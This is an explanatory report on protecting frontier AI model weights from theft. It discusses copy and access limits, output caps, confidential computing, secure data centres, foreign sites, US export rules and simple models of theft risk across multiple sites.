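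The developer then moves the copies it has kept onto dedicated machines in its chosen locations. Each move adds a copy until staff erase the original files. The developer must also decide at this stage whether to close any sites. In the example, the five buildings account for most of the nine remaining sets, so reducing the number much further would mean closing at least one building.

Controls on new copies should probably start before the security team finishes deleting old ones, or researchers will keep making more. RAND's SL3 procedure, which requires several people to approve each copy, would work for this. Thiergart and colleagues suggest enforcing joint approval technically, for instance by splitting a secret key among several people. An employee acting alone then could not bypass the rule.

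Access should also expire. At SL3, RAND would require everyone to renew their permissions periodically. Someone who moved to another team would then lose access when their permission lapsed, even if their manager forgot to remove them. A developer could likewise give each research copy of the weights an end date, after which the team would have to justify keeping it or delete it.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has since expanded SL3 into a framework of 262 security controls against organised crime and insiders, covering 31 routes of attack that RAND's researchers consider highly feasible. Like the draft SL5 standard, it builds on the catalogue of controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. RAND designed the controls so that an organisation could introduce them in stages within six to 12 months. That is a design goal for SL3 as a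 whole, so it is only a rough guide to how long a large developer would need to bring its copies under control. Enclaves would take much longer, because the developer has to plan buildings and order specialised hardware years ahead.

None of these steps can undo an earlier theft. If someone copied the weights before the clean-up, that copy may already be in use elsewhere, however well the developer guards its own.

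### How few people are enough

RAND's experts disagreed about whether to restrict access to the low tens of people. They also disagreed about the SL4 and SL5 measures that would most damage productivity, collaboration and company culture, and their estimates of the benefits and drawbacks differed widely.

RAND argued that restricted interfaces, software tools that let staff use a model without reading its weights, can greatly reduce the productivity lost when fewer people have direct access. The developer can then keep that group small while many more people continue their research.

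But rebuilding the tools would take work. RAND acknowledged that much existing software, including popular programs for finding faults in models and studying their internals, gives users full access to the weights. Researchers who depend on these programs would have to wait for safer versions or work on an isolated network. Some of these researchers study how to make models safer, so delaying their work would hurt safety as well as the business. RAND reported experts' opinions about lost productivity but did not measure it.

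The disagreement over numbers looks smaller if the developer limits each kind of access separately. Few employees need to copy a complete model, so limiting that permission to 20 people, which is already in the low tens, should disrupt little work. Applying the same limit to everyone who works directly with the weights would be much more disruptive, and RAND's own figure for that group was 50. A developer could start with the limit on copying and reduce direct access as better tools become available.

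## The case for protecting many copies where they run

A developer that deletes its old checkpoints and forgotten files may still have thousands of copies in use. In the earlier example, the fleet of 100,000 chips would still hold 6,250 loaded copies. Some people therefore want developers to put most of their effort into making each copy hard to steal, and less into limiting the number of copies.

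The best argument for protecting many copies where they run is that a thief needs only one. Closing three of five sites does not protect the other two, where the model still runs on machines that serve customers. A method of sealing the weights inside a machine may be expensive to design, but the developer can then use it on every machine it has. The method might also work on machines that belong to someone else. *AI Security Priorities* notes that a developer could run a closed model on a customer's server, or on an internet provider's equipment, and still keep control of the weights.

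### Using the weights without copying them

At SL3, RAND would let authorised staff access the weights only through an interface that makes copying difficult. RAND describes three such interfaces for different kinds of work.

The most restrictive option is a list of functions that the security team has reviewed. The public service can work this way, taking in text and returning text. Researchers who train the model further need more than text, so RAND suggests two extra functions for them, neither of which returns the weights. One takes text already converted into numbers and returns the output of the model's last layer. The other takes the researcher's corrections to that output, works backwards through the model and returns the matching corrections to the input.

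The security team has to look for indirect ways of copying the weights as well as obvious ones. If a function returns one weight per call, a program could copy the whole model by calling it 2 trillion times. RAND also warns against a function that lets researchers score the model by any formula they choose, because someone could pick formulas whose scores reveal the weights.

Some researchers need to run code that nobody has reviewed. For them, RAND suggests a server with one connection that only accepts code and data, and another that returns results at a very low speed. Researchers can use the weights freely on the server, but the slow connection lets them copy out very little.

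The third interface is the isolated, device-free room mentioned earlier, where engineers can read the weights freely. RAND thought it was promising for work that needs the most flexibility, but more expensive and harder to scale up. Its security depends on people being unable to carry much out of the room in their heads or on paper, and on guards finding any hidden device.

### How long an output limit delays a thief

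RAND's example of an output limit is 400 kilobytes an hour, or about 111 bytes a second. (RAND gives the speed as about 100 bits a second, which is roughly nine times too low.) At that speed, 3.5 gigabytes can leave in a year, so a thief would need about 285 years to take a 1-terabyte model.

RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month and limiting the number of accounts, for instance to 50. At that rate, one dishonest researcher would need 83 years to take a terabyte of weights, but a thief who controlled all 50 accounts could do it in 20 months.

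That quota looks too generous by RAND's own standard. Fifty accounts using their full quotas could remove 600 gigabytes a year, or 60 percent of the model, while RAND's example of a suitable total is less than 1 percent a year. To stay within 1 percent, the 50 researchers would have to share 10 gigabytes a year, or about 17 megabytes a month each.

A thief may also need much less than the full terabyte. If each weight takes up one byte, compressing it to half a byte, as described earlier, would halve the files. Many models also use a "mixture of experts" design, which divides part of the network into sections and uses only some of them for each fragment of text. RAND thought that stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities. Together, these two reductions would shrink 1 terabyte to 125 gigabytes. Because thieves may find other ways to reduce the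 amount they need, RAND advises developers to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the model's size in memory, and preferably less.

| Limit on a 1-terabyte model | Data that can leave in a year | Time to take 1 terabyte | Time to take an effective 100 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server at 400 kilobytes an hour | 3.5 gigabytes | 285 years | 29 years |
| One account at 1 gigabyte a month | 12 gigabytes | 83 years | 8 years |
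| Fifty accounts at 1 gigabyte a month each | 600 gigabytes | 20 months | 2 months |
| 5 percent of the model's size a year | 50 gigabytes | 20 years | 2 years |

With the smaller size, the 50-account quota gives the security team only two months to notice a theft. RAND would let the same total, 50 gigabytes a month, leave an isolated network at SL5. But several people would have to review and approve every transfer, so the developer would not rely on the limit alone.

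The table's last row is RAND's example for SL4, where the limit applies to every connection, including the one to the public. Hardware, such as a cable with limited capacity, would enforce the limit, so an attacker could not remove it by taking over the software.

A popular service would be very hard to run under such a cap. Fifty gigabytes a year is about 1,600 bytes a second. A token of English text takes roughly four bytes, so the whole system could send about 400 tokens a second. If each user received 40 tokens a second, it could serve about ten people at a time.

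A developer could try to get around this by dividing its machines into many protected setups, each with its own cap, since RAND allows more than one. But every setup would hold the same weights. If 1,000 setups could each release 5 percent of the model's size a year, together they could release the equivalent of 50 complete models. A thief who controlled all of them could take a different piece from each and have the whole model in about a week. The thief would have to displace customers' answers or hide data inside them, which the security team might notice. Still, the caps protect the model less as the developer adds setups, so the number of copies matters again.

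RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about output limits. Some thought the limits would be an extremely useful defence and would hardly interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and would severely harm that work. Both sides may be right about different systems. A researcher who needs a few charts and test scores can work under a tight limit, but a public chatbot has to send out enormous amounts of text.

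Thiergart and colleagues would use physical caps around weight enclaves, where the model serves only the developer's own staff and research programs. They suggest processing results inside the enclave to leave more room under the cap. For example, software could send out only a model's answer, without the reasoning it writes first. They acknowledge that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the results that need to leave.

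That condition may stop holding if smaller models become dangerous. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, estimates that leaking a model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take more than three years at 5 kilobits a second. The estimate supports tolerating very slow leaks, because stopping them completely would cost far more. But RAND's 50 accounts could extract the same 70 gigabytes in about six weeks, even without compression. RAND warned that output limits might become untenable if much smaller models gained capabilities too dangerous to spread.

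### How confidential computing hides the weights

Confidential computing tries to stop a thief from reading the weights at all, whereas an output limit only slows a thief who can already read them. Encryption can protect weights on a disk or crossing a network, but a chip has to decrypt them to calculate with them. Somebody who controls the machine could then normally read them from its memory. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected area of the hardware that the machine's owner cannot read.

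RAND's conditions and the draft SL5 standard together imply roughly the following steps:

1. The chip checks that its software carries a valid digital signature, and refuses to run any other code.
2. It produces an attestation, a report of the software it is running. The chip signs the report with an identity key that its manufacturer built in, so another machine cannot impersonate it.
3. The developer's system compares the report with its list of audited programs. If they match, the system sends the encrypted weights. The key that unlocks them is one the chip generated inside the protected area and never releases.
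4. The user's question arrives encrypted. Inside the protected area, the approved program unlocks the question and the weights and runs the model.
5. The program sends out the model's answer, encrypted for the user. It has no function for sending out the weights or the key.

The developer, the hosting partner and the customer then have less need to trust one another. Irregular, a security company, explains that the customer can use attestation to check that a program will not copy or leak the data it receives. The developer can use the same attestation report to check what the host is doing with the model weights. Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, wrote a paper with Anthropic that treats the customer's data and the developer's model as two separate things to protect. A cloud company's promise to keep prompts private therefore does not show that it cannot read the weights.

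In the version Nvidia describes, the model's decryption key comes from outside the protected area after the machine passes attestation. This should make it easier to load one encrypted model onto thousands of machines. However, another system has to store the key and control its release, and a thief who broke into that system might not need to attack the chips. RAND's condition that the key exist only inside the protected area is stricter, but it makes adding machines harder.

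The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about output limits and access lists but overwhelmingly supported confidential computing. RAND included it at SL4 even though, in mid-2024, it considered the version for AI chips too immature for commercial use. By July 2026, according to *AI Security Priorities*, Microsoft was working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to services that run finished models. The gap between demonstrations and working services was still substantial. Staff have to manage keys across many machines and investigate suspected break-ins without looking inside the protected area.

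Adoption figures for business in general are more encouraging. VentureBeat reported that 18 percent of organisations already used confidential computing in production and another 57 percent were piloting it. The figures come from a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology. They cover organisations of all kinds, so they do not show how many frontier models have this protection.

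### Gaps in the chips on sale

Thiergart and colleagues found that commercial AI chips do not yet meet the needs of SL5. Their main example is Blackwell, a recent generation of Nvidia chips. An AI chip gets its programs and data from an ordinary processor. Blackwell relies on a protected area in that processor to help keep outsiders out of the AI chip's memory and to verify its code. An attacker who defeats the processor's protection may therefore be able to reach the weights. The draft standard would require the AI chip to protect its own memory and verify its own code, even when an attacker fully controls the processor.

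Approved code can also leak the weights. A program that runs a model consists of many small operations. Each may be harmless alone, but an attacker who can choose their order might combine them to send the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues call this a composition attack and say that current chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

Two defences seem promising. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the chip's built-in software checks that operations run in an approved sequence, so the design does not rely on the ordinary processor being trustworthy. A developer could instead merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or in combination. The developer could do this without waiting for chip makers, but its own software would become more complicated.

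The draft also requires encryption on the links between chips, since a frontier model is too large for one chip. VentureBeat describes Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as offering encryption across a whole rack of chips. This should help with the links, but it doesn't show that Rubin meets the draft's other requirements.

Physical access remains a weakness. The weights have to be unencrypted somewhere while a chip calculates with them, and a skilled person at the machine has more options than a remote attacker. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing on AI chips did not protect against physical attacks. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues reported that commercial chip makers still excluded such attacks from the threats they design against.

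The draft calls for chips that detect tampering and suggests they might respond by erasing their secrets. Developers would need to persuade manufacturers to add such features early in a chip's design, because hardware takes years to develop. Developers would also have to trust the manufacturer, since someone who altered a chip in the factory could bypass the protections. Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers test a sample of chips on delivery, for instance to check that they reject unsigned software.

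A developer that runs the same weights on several kinds of chip has a further problem, because a thief can target whichever kind lacks protection. Anthropic runs its models on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, as well as on Amazon's and Nvidia's chips. The blogger elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. *AI Security Priorities* adds that there is no common standard for checking attestations from different manufacturers, so a developer has to build and maintain a separate process for each.

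### A data centre built for finished models

Anyone who doubts that chips alone can protect the weights can also secure the facility around the chips. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities built specifically to run trained models at SL5.

The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, so an attacker who breaks into one should find it harder to reach the others. It uses data diodes, which physically allow data to travel in only one direction. An attacker cannot send weights out through a diode that carries questions in, whatever software they install.

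Answers still have to leave, so the rules for communication between the parts need to be right. RAND proposes formally verifying these rules, which means proving mathematically that the design meets its specification for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs engineers try. Such proofs are easier for small, simple components, and RAND would include only the features the facility needs. A proof cannot cover threats the specification leaves out, such as a corrupt technician.

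RAND says that developers could build these facilities now with proven technology. It is more optimistic than in 2024, when it considered SL5 out of reach, but the task is also narrower. The new facilities would only run finished models, so researchers would have to train them elsewhere. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. Until somebody builds a prototype, there will be no direct evidence that the parts work together.

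The facility would have limited connections to the outside, fixed software and tight restrictions on who can enter. RAND acknowledges that these constraints make the design unsuitable for many uses, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would be difficult for a company that changes its public chatbot every few weeks.

### Modules that never release the weights

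A hardware module would build similar restrictions into a single device. *AI Security Priorities* lists a "secure weight module" among its ten most important projects and describes it as specialised, tamper-resistant hardware that protects weights against theft or misuse. RAND's 2024 study describes in more detail how one might work.

Similar devices already protect small secrets. The organisations that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most valuable keys in hardware security modules, which can sign a certificate without giving the key to the person who requests the signature. RAND would extend the idea to AI by keeping the weights inside the device. The hardware would sit in a tamper-proof case and let people run the model and train it further in limited ways, but it would have no function for releasing the weights.

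RAND thought this approach far more robust than its other proposals, because no employee or group of employees could get the weights out. There would also be fewer settings to get wrong. The approach would not stop customers from misusing their legitimate access, for example by collecting enough answers to train an imitation of the model.

The obvious difficulty is that the example model fills 2 terabytes and runs on 16 chips, while a website key takes up a few thousand bytes at most. Either each module would need to contain all 16 chips, or several modules would need to exchange data quickly without exposing it. The example fleet would need 6,250 sets of this equipment.

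RAND left open how the developer could safely load the weights into more modules when demand rises, since any function that copies the weights is a possible way to steal them. It also left open how modules would share changes to the weights during training, and how to stop a thief from working out the weights from many training requests. RAND suggested that the developer might train the model on an isolated network and load it into modules there. Of the storage devices holding the weights, only the modules could then leave that network.

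The 2026 agenda still lists such a module as something to design and build. The agenda's experts ranked confidential computing fourth and the secure weight module eighth in importance. Neither made the list of the ten most cost-effective projects, which accounted for each project's difficulty and how much work others were already doing on it. Fourteen people at a workshop gave the scores and seven others judged difficulty, so small differences in rank mean little.

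### How far protection can replace limits

Confidential computing could replace some limits on the number of people with access. If a host's administrators cannot read the weights, the developer has less reason to count those administrators toward the limit, as it does its own engineers. Extra stored copies also add less risk when they are encrypted and the only keys are inside protected chips. The developer could then keep more backups, but it would need to carefully track the keys and every place where unencrypted weights exist.

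Confidential computing is much less developed for training and research. *AI Security Priorities* notes that most current work concerns finished models, although training systems hold checkpoints that may be just as valuable. Researchers who study a model's internals also need more freedom than a short list of approved functions allows. Isolated rooms and weight enclaves suit this work better, though under the draft standard each enclave would still have to stay inside one facility.

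With today's hardware, the case for running many copies of a finished model is stronger when they share one guarded building than when they are spread across many. The same walls and guards can protect 1,000 copies. Each new site needs its own people to keep attackers away from the machines, because the chips cannot yet be relied on to protect the weights from someone with physical access. RAND's SL4 measures therefore combine confidential computing with guards and separate rooms.

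A flaw in a widely used chip would also affect every copy running on it. New software might fix some flaws, but others could require replacing the chips, which could take many months for a fleet of 100,000. If exploiting the flaw required physical access, a developer with five sites would have to guard those five in the meantime, while one with sealed servers in hundreds of customers' buildings would have to rely on the customers to guard them, or switch the servers off.

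## The case for wide distribution, including sites abroad

Some people think developers should accept keeping model weights at many sites, including sites abroad, even though chips cannot yet protect the weights from whoever controls the building. They argue that an enemy can easily disable a model that runs in only a few places, and that foreign allies and customers have good reasons to want a copy nearby. Some also doubt that stolen weights are worth enough to justify strict limits, or that any limits would stop a determined state.

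### Few sites make few targets

The Iranian strikes that damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 are the best evidence for the argument about targets. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Amazon Web Services as reporting structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. The guards, fences and cameras at such sites are meant to keep out intruders and can't stop missiles.

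AWS plans for the loss of a building. It divides each region into at least three "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centres. The zones are some distance apart but all within 100 kilometres of one another. When one data centre fails, others in its zone normally take over. During the war, one zone in Bahrain failed in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that AWS admitted the war damage exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand.

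In September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026). Most customers had already moved, as AWS had advised after the first strikes. They restored backups in other regions or copied whatever they could still reach, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. The damage interrupted service for everyone who relied on those machines, but only customers with no copy elsewhere permanently lost their data.

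The risk of losing the only copy of a model justifies a second location but not a dozen, because a developer can protect itself against permanent loss very cheaply. A developer that runs a model in Bahrain has the same files at home, so it would lose computing capacity in a strike there, but not the model. Even a developer with a single site could keep an encrypted backup on disconnected drives in a distant vault, with the key stored somewhere else. Given what happened in Bahrain, the vault should be much more than 100 kilometres away.

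Keeping the service running is a better reason to have more sites. If the example fleet of 100,000 chips is split equally between two buildings, losing one halves the service. With ten buildings, losing one reduces it by only a tenth. Some users may be unable to wait for repairs. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that the US military runs an unclassified version of Claude on AWS and did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations.

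A developer could get part of this benefit without spreading the weights, by reserving chips at a standby site and loading the model only when another site fails. Sending the 2-terabyte example model over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take about 27 minutes. The standby site would need full security beforehand, or the developer would be moving its most valuable files into a poorly protected building during an emergency. The developer would also need to secure the damaged site, since disk drives can survive an attack that disables the alarms and forces the guards to leave.

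The UAE seems to be moving towards more sites. It had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, in The Straits Times, reports that Reuters' sources now expect a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering building some of them underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains. G42, the Emirati AI company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned.

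Dispersal reduces the damage each missile can do, but it gives a thief more buildings to try if each one holds weights. Building underground may help against both dangers, because a bunker with one or two entrances is harder to bomb and easier to guard, but it would cost more and take longer. In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map of the campus's first phase, a $30 billion complex called Stargate UAE, though Help Net Security notes that the threatened strike did not occur.

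### Local processing and national control

Many customers abroad want a model to run in their own country, and their reasons affect how many copies the developer has to make. If a law only requires that data stay in the country, one site run by the developer can serve every customer there. If the law covers a group of countries, one site may be enough for all of them. But a bank or ministry that doesn't let data leave its building needs an on-premises deployment, so each such customer needs its own copy. The developer can reduce the risk from these copies by sending a smaller model, as Google does with some installations of Gemini.

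Governments often want more than local processing. Researchers at the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratory define AI sovereignty as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies, according to Help Net Security. They compare a country that relies on foreign AI to one that buys combat aircraft it cannot design or build, and so depends on a supplier that can cut it off.

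A local copy does not necessarily remove that dependence. Google's connected servers shut down after 30 minutes without contact, so a government using one would still need Google's cooperation every day. An air-gapped server would keep working through a dispute, but the developer would lose a safeguard because it could not switch the server off remotely after a break-in.

Another argument for sites abroad is diplomatic. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. American companies would have less to offer in such a deal if they refused to run their best models in allied countries, and those countries could turn to models that Chinese companies publish for download.

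However, the host of a foreign site may be close to the local government. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. UAE officials could therefore get much closer to the machines than most other foreign officials could, though this doesn't mean that the UAE would try to copy an American model. Today's AI chips offer little protection against skilled people with physical access. The developer could post its own guards, but they could not stop the local army or police from entering.

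It is also unclear how soon the campus will hold any frontier weights. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said the first phase will be able to connect every government agency and business in the UAE to the world's most advanced models. OpenAI had planned to take a fifth of the full campus. More than a year later it had not signed a lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tom's Hardware cites.

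### The US export rule on model weights

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, tried to limit which countries could receive closed model weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models to the existing controls on AI chips.

According to a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control would at first apply to models trained with at least 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). If each chip in the 100,000-chip fleet averaged 400 trillion operations a second, the fleet would reach that total in about 29 days. Companies would need authorisation to send these models' weights to a broad set of countries. The rule would also cover some weights trained outside the United States on advanced chips made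 with American technology.

The control had wide exceptions. A company headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could export its closed weights without individual permission, except to countries under an arms embargo. BIS set security conditions for storing weights abroad. The control did not cover open-weight models, or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight models.

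By this description, an American developer could still have put its own model in the UAE if it met the security conditions. The rule therefore governed who could receive the weights and how well they had to guard them, but it did not limit the number of sites.

On 13 May 2025, soon after the rule took effect, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind and replace the rule, and would not enforce it in the meantime. But the department did not complete the formal repeal. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the order not to enforce was a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the 2025 rule, including its controls on weights, remained legally in effect. It warned exporters to consider the risk of later penalties, because the government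 has five years to bring a case.

In July 2026 BIS set new terms for chips going to the UAE, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Three groups can now receive advanced AI chips there without a licence:

- Agencies of the UAE government, but not state-owned companies or contractors.
- G42 and its affiliate Core42, until 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives further notice. To stay approved after that, they must either become American companies or apply again.
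- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries. Anthropic is not on the list.

The new terms do not mention model weights, though BIS can attach conditions on weights to chip exports, as it has done for China and Macau. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists one such condition, which bars buyers that rent out computing power from passing on weights trained on the chips to users they have not disclosed, or without permission from BIS. Even this condition covers only models trained on the exported chips, so it does not apply to a finished model that an American company brings with it.

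A developer that puts closed weights in a Gulf data centre faces a 2025 rule that the government does not enforce and a 2026 rule about chips. General restrictions on dangerous end uses still apply. Specific requirements for guards, staff or output limits would have to come from the agreement between the two governments, the developer's contract with its host, or the developer's own policy.

BIS justified the new terms partly by citing the UAE's record on export controls and the American export officer who monitors trade there. These are reasonable grounds for trusting a country with chips, because an inspector can count chips and notice if some are missing. They are much weaker grounds for trusting it with weights, which can leak without anything going missing.

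### What stolen weights are worth

The case for wide distribution would be much stronger if stolen weights were worth little. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), argues that their value could fall if developers improve models mainly by using more computing power on each answer. A thief would still have to pay for that computing power.

Ord asks what would happen if the computing used for training stayed at about GPT-4's level while the computing used to produce answers grew a hundredfold. A thief who stole the weights would save only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which has been falling by a factor of about four each year as chips and methods improve. Starting from RAND's estimate of $78 million for GPT-4, the saving would be about $20 million after one year and $5 million after two.

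Running the model would soon cost more than that. At RAND's price of half a cent per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs half a cent. An answer that took a hundred times as much computing would cost 50 cents, and a thief who sold a million of those a day would spend $78 million on computing in just over five months. Anyone who wanted to compete with the developer's public service would therefore save only a small part of the total cost by stealing the weights.

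The argument depends on training having levelled off, which does not seem to have happened. *AI Security Priorities* put the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026, several times the estimate for GPT-4. Ord also considers a path in which developers use the extra computing during training, letting a model work on problems at great length and then training the next model on its best answers. Weights produced this way would contain the results of a great deal of expensive computing, so stealing them would save the thief more.

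Ord's argument is also weaker for a model with dangerous cyber skills, because an attacker may need only a few successful break-ins. RAND's $1 million budget for a crime syndicate's operation would buy 2 million of the 50-cent answers. Ord points out that a user can spend 1,000 times the normal amount on a single hard problem, and that extra computing helps most when the answer can be checked, as in programming. Looking for software flaws fits this well, since an attacker can test whether an attack works.

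#### How long a stolen lead lasts

Stolen weights also lose value as open models, which anyone can download, catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. With that gap, a thief who needed three months to copy a newly released model would be ahead of open models for only about one month.

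An average lag for general ability may not apply to cyber skills, where open models could be closer or much further behind. Even if it does, four months could matter a lot. Restricting a new model to approved users gives them time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. A thief with the weights can look for the same flaws during that time. Open models may match the stolen one a few months later, but any attacks in the meantime will already have done damage.

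A short lag is therefore a better argument for distributing a model widely later than for doing so from the start. A developer could keep a new model with dangerous skills at a few sites, then send it to more countries once downloadable models can do the same things. The 2025 US rule used a similar test when it exempted closed models weaker than the best open ones. The developer would have to compare models on the specific skills it considers dangerous, since a model could be ordinary at most tasks and still be far ahead at breaking into computers.

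#### Know-how that leaks anyway

A thief might prefer the know-how behind a model to its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Learning a year's worth of a developer's improvements could therefore cut a thief's computing needs by nearly two thirds.

Such know-how is also hard to contain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways in which it could leak, and the experts they consulted thought many of those involving people were highly feasible even for amateurs. Some important ideas are very short, and participants in their workshop said that someone could give away one as important as attention, the central mechanism of modern language models, in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. If the method for building the next model can leak like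 this, the argument goes, it makes little sense to spend so much on guarding the current one's files.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not draw that conclusion. They treat securing the weights as the foundation for securing know-how. They also think a developer could reasonably aim to secure its weights to level 4 and its know-how only to level 2, if it believes thieves are more likely to target the weights.

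Whether weights or know-how are more useful depends on who steals them, since know-how is of little use without the chips and engineers to apply it. A state that has both may prefer know-how, but a criminal group would usually get more from the weights. A small team can still use some know-how, because some methods for improving a finished model are cheap enough to apply to one it has downloaded. Leaks of know-how are therefore a reason to question very expensive protection against the most capable states, but they do not justify putting weights where a criminal group could take them.

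### Whether determined states can be stopped

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage half-jokingly uses the term "security doomers" for people who believe that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees with them but takes their case seriously.

States have broken into some well-guarded places. Chinese hackers took millions of security-clearance applications from the US government's personnel office. The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's uranium plant at Natanz with the computer program Stuxnet, in an operation that reportedly cost about $1 billion. A state can try many routes and needs only one to work. AI companies are also hard to defend because they use code and hardware from many suppliers and change their systems constantly.

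Strict security could also drive away the people who build the models. Brundage, writing soon after GPT-4.5's release in early 2025, thought no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company in such a close race could not accept a measure that halved the speed of its research or sent researchers to a rival. Requiring everyone to hold a US security clearance would not work either, since many of the most important researchers are not American citizens.

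Brundage replies that developers do not need to protect everything equally well. He expects many research secrets to leak, because a person can remember them and pass them on in a sentence or two. Weights are much easier to protect, because nobody can memorise a file of several terabytes, and developers can secure it with restricted interfaces and output limits without disrupting most people's work.

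Brundage points out that other organisations already protect valuable secrets that they use every day. His examples are website keys, which billions of people rely on, and nuclear weapons, which countries have protected from theft while keeping them ready for use. He wants stealing weights to cost much more than training an equivalent model, though he does not expect perfect security.

Making theft cost more than training is a more realistic goal than stopping every attack, but it works best against a state that could train the model itself. If a theft would cost $1 billion and training would cost $300 million, such a state has little reason to steal. A state that lacks the chips or the know-how for training might still pay the higher price, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one.

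Brundage's comparisons to nuclear weapons and website keys also have limits. A guard would notice if a nuclear weapon went missing, but not if someone copied a file. A website key fits inside one small device, while a popular model needs thousands of chips and could not serve the public under a strict output limit. His reply is therefore more convincing for a model that a developer uses internally than for one it sells to the public.

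His reply also does not settle how many sites a developer should have. He imagines a company's data centres with inspected cables and armed guards, where nobody is alone near the chips and the weights cannot leave unless several people approve. A developer could pay for these controls at more than one site, but a site abroad would also need a host government that respects them.

Even if the most capable states can always get in eventually, how hard they have to try still matters. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run more than a hundred standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. If a standard operation is enough to take the weights, a state can steal from every developer and come back for each new model, whereas a theft that needs a top-priority operation forces it to give up something else it badly wants.

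## How much each extra copy or site adds to the risk of theft

A developer that opens a sixth site gives thieves one more place to try to steal the weights. How much this adds to the risk depends on how well the developer protects the new site and whether a thief who failed at the other five might still succeed there. The added risk can therefore vary widely, and nobody has published the figures needed to calculate it for a real developer.

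### The risk with separate sites

Suppose each site has a chance p of having its weights stolen in a given year, independently of the other sites. The chance that all n sites avoid theft that year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the yearly chance of theft at each site, is 2 percent, a figure invented for illustration, the total yearly risk is 2 percent with one site, 9.6 percent with five and 33 percent with twenty. Extra years raise the risk in the same way, so one site also has a 9.6 percent risk over five years. If stolen weights are worth having for only four months, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models trail closed ones, the risk with five sites over that period is 3.3 percent.

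Real sites differ in how well they are guarded. If four sites each have a 2 percent chance of theft and a fifth has a 20 percent chance, the total risk is 26 percent. Closing the weak site reduces the total to 7.8 percent, while closing the other four reduces it only to 20 percent. Raising the weak site to the standard of the others would reduce it to 9.6 percent, which is nearly as good as closing it.

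The weak site matters even more if the thief can make only one attempt and knows which site to choose. The risk of theft is then 20 percent with the weak site and 2 percent without it, whether the developer has four good sites or forty. RAND estimates that a leading cyber power can run enough standard operations to try every site, but may not be able to run enough top-priority ones.

The formula counts sites because copies behind the same defences tend to be equally easy to steal. In the example fleet, each of the five buildings has 1,250 loaded copies, and a thief who can reach one copy can probably reach the others in that building. A second stored copy on the same locked-down storage system also adds little risk. But a forgotten copy on a poorly protected server counts as another site with a high p, even if the server is in the same building.

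### The risk when sites share a flaw

A developer's sites usually have a lot in common. They may run the same software, and the same engineers may be able to log in to all of them. A thief who finds a flaw in that software needs only one copy of the weights and could take it from any site, so a twentieth site adds nothing to the risk from that flaw.

The table holds the risk from a single site at 2 percent and varies the share that comes from causes common to all sites. In the middle case, each site has a 0.5 percent chance of a theft from causes specific to that site, and there is a 1.5 percent chance of an attack that works at every site.

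| Number of sites | All of the risk is separate | Three quarters of the risk is shared | All of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 percent | 2 percent | 2 percent |
| 5 | 9.6 percent | 3.9 percent | 2 percent |
| 20 | 33 percent | 11 percent | 2 percent |

Going from twenty sites to five therefore removes nearly 24 percentage points of risk, or 7, or none.

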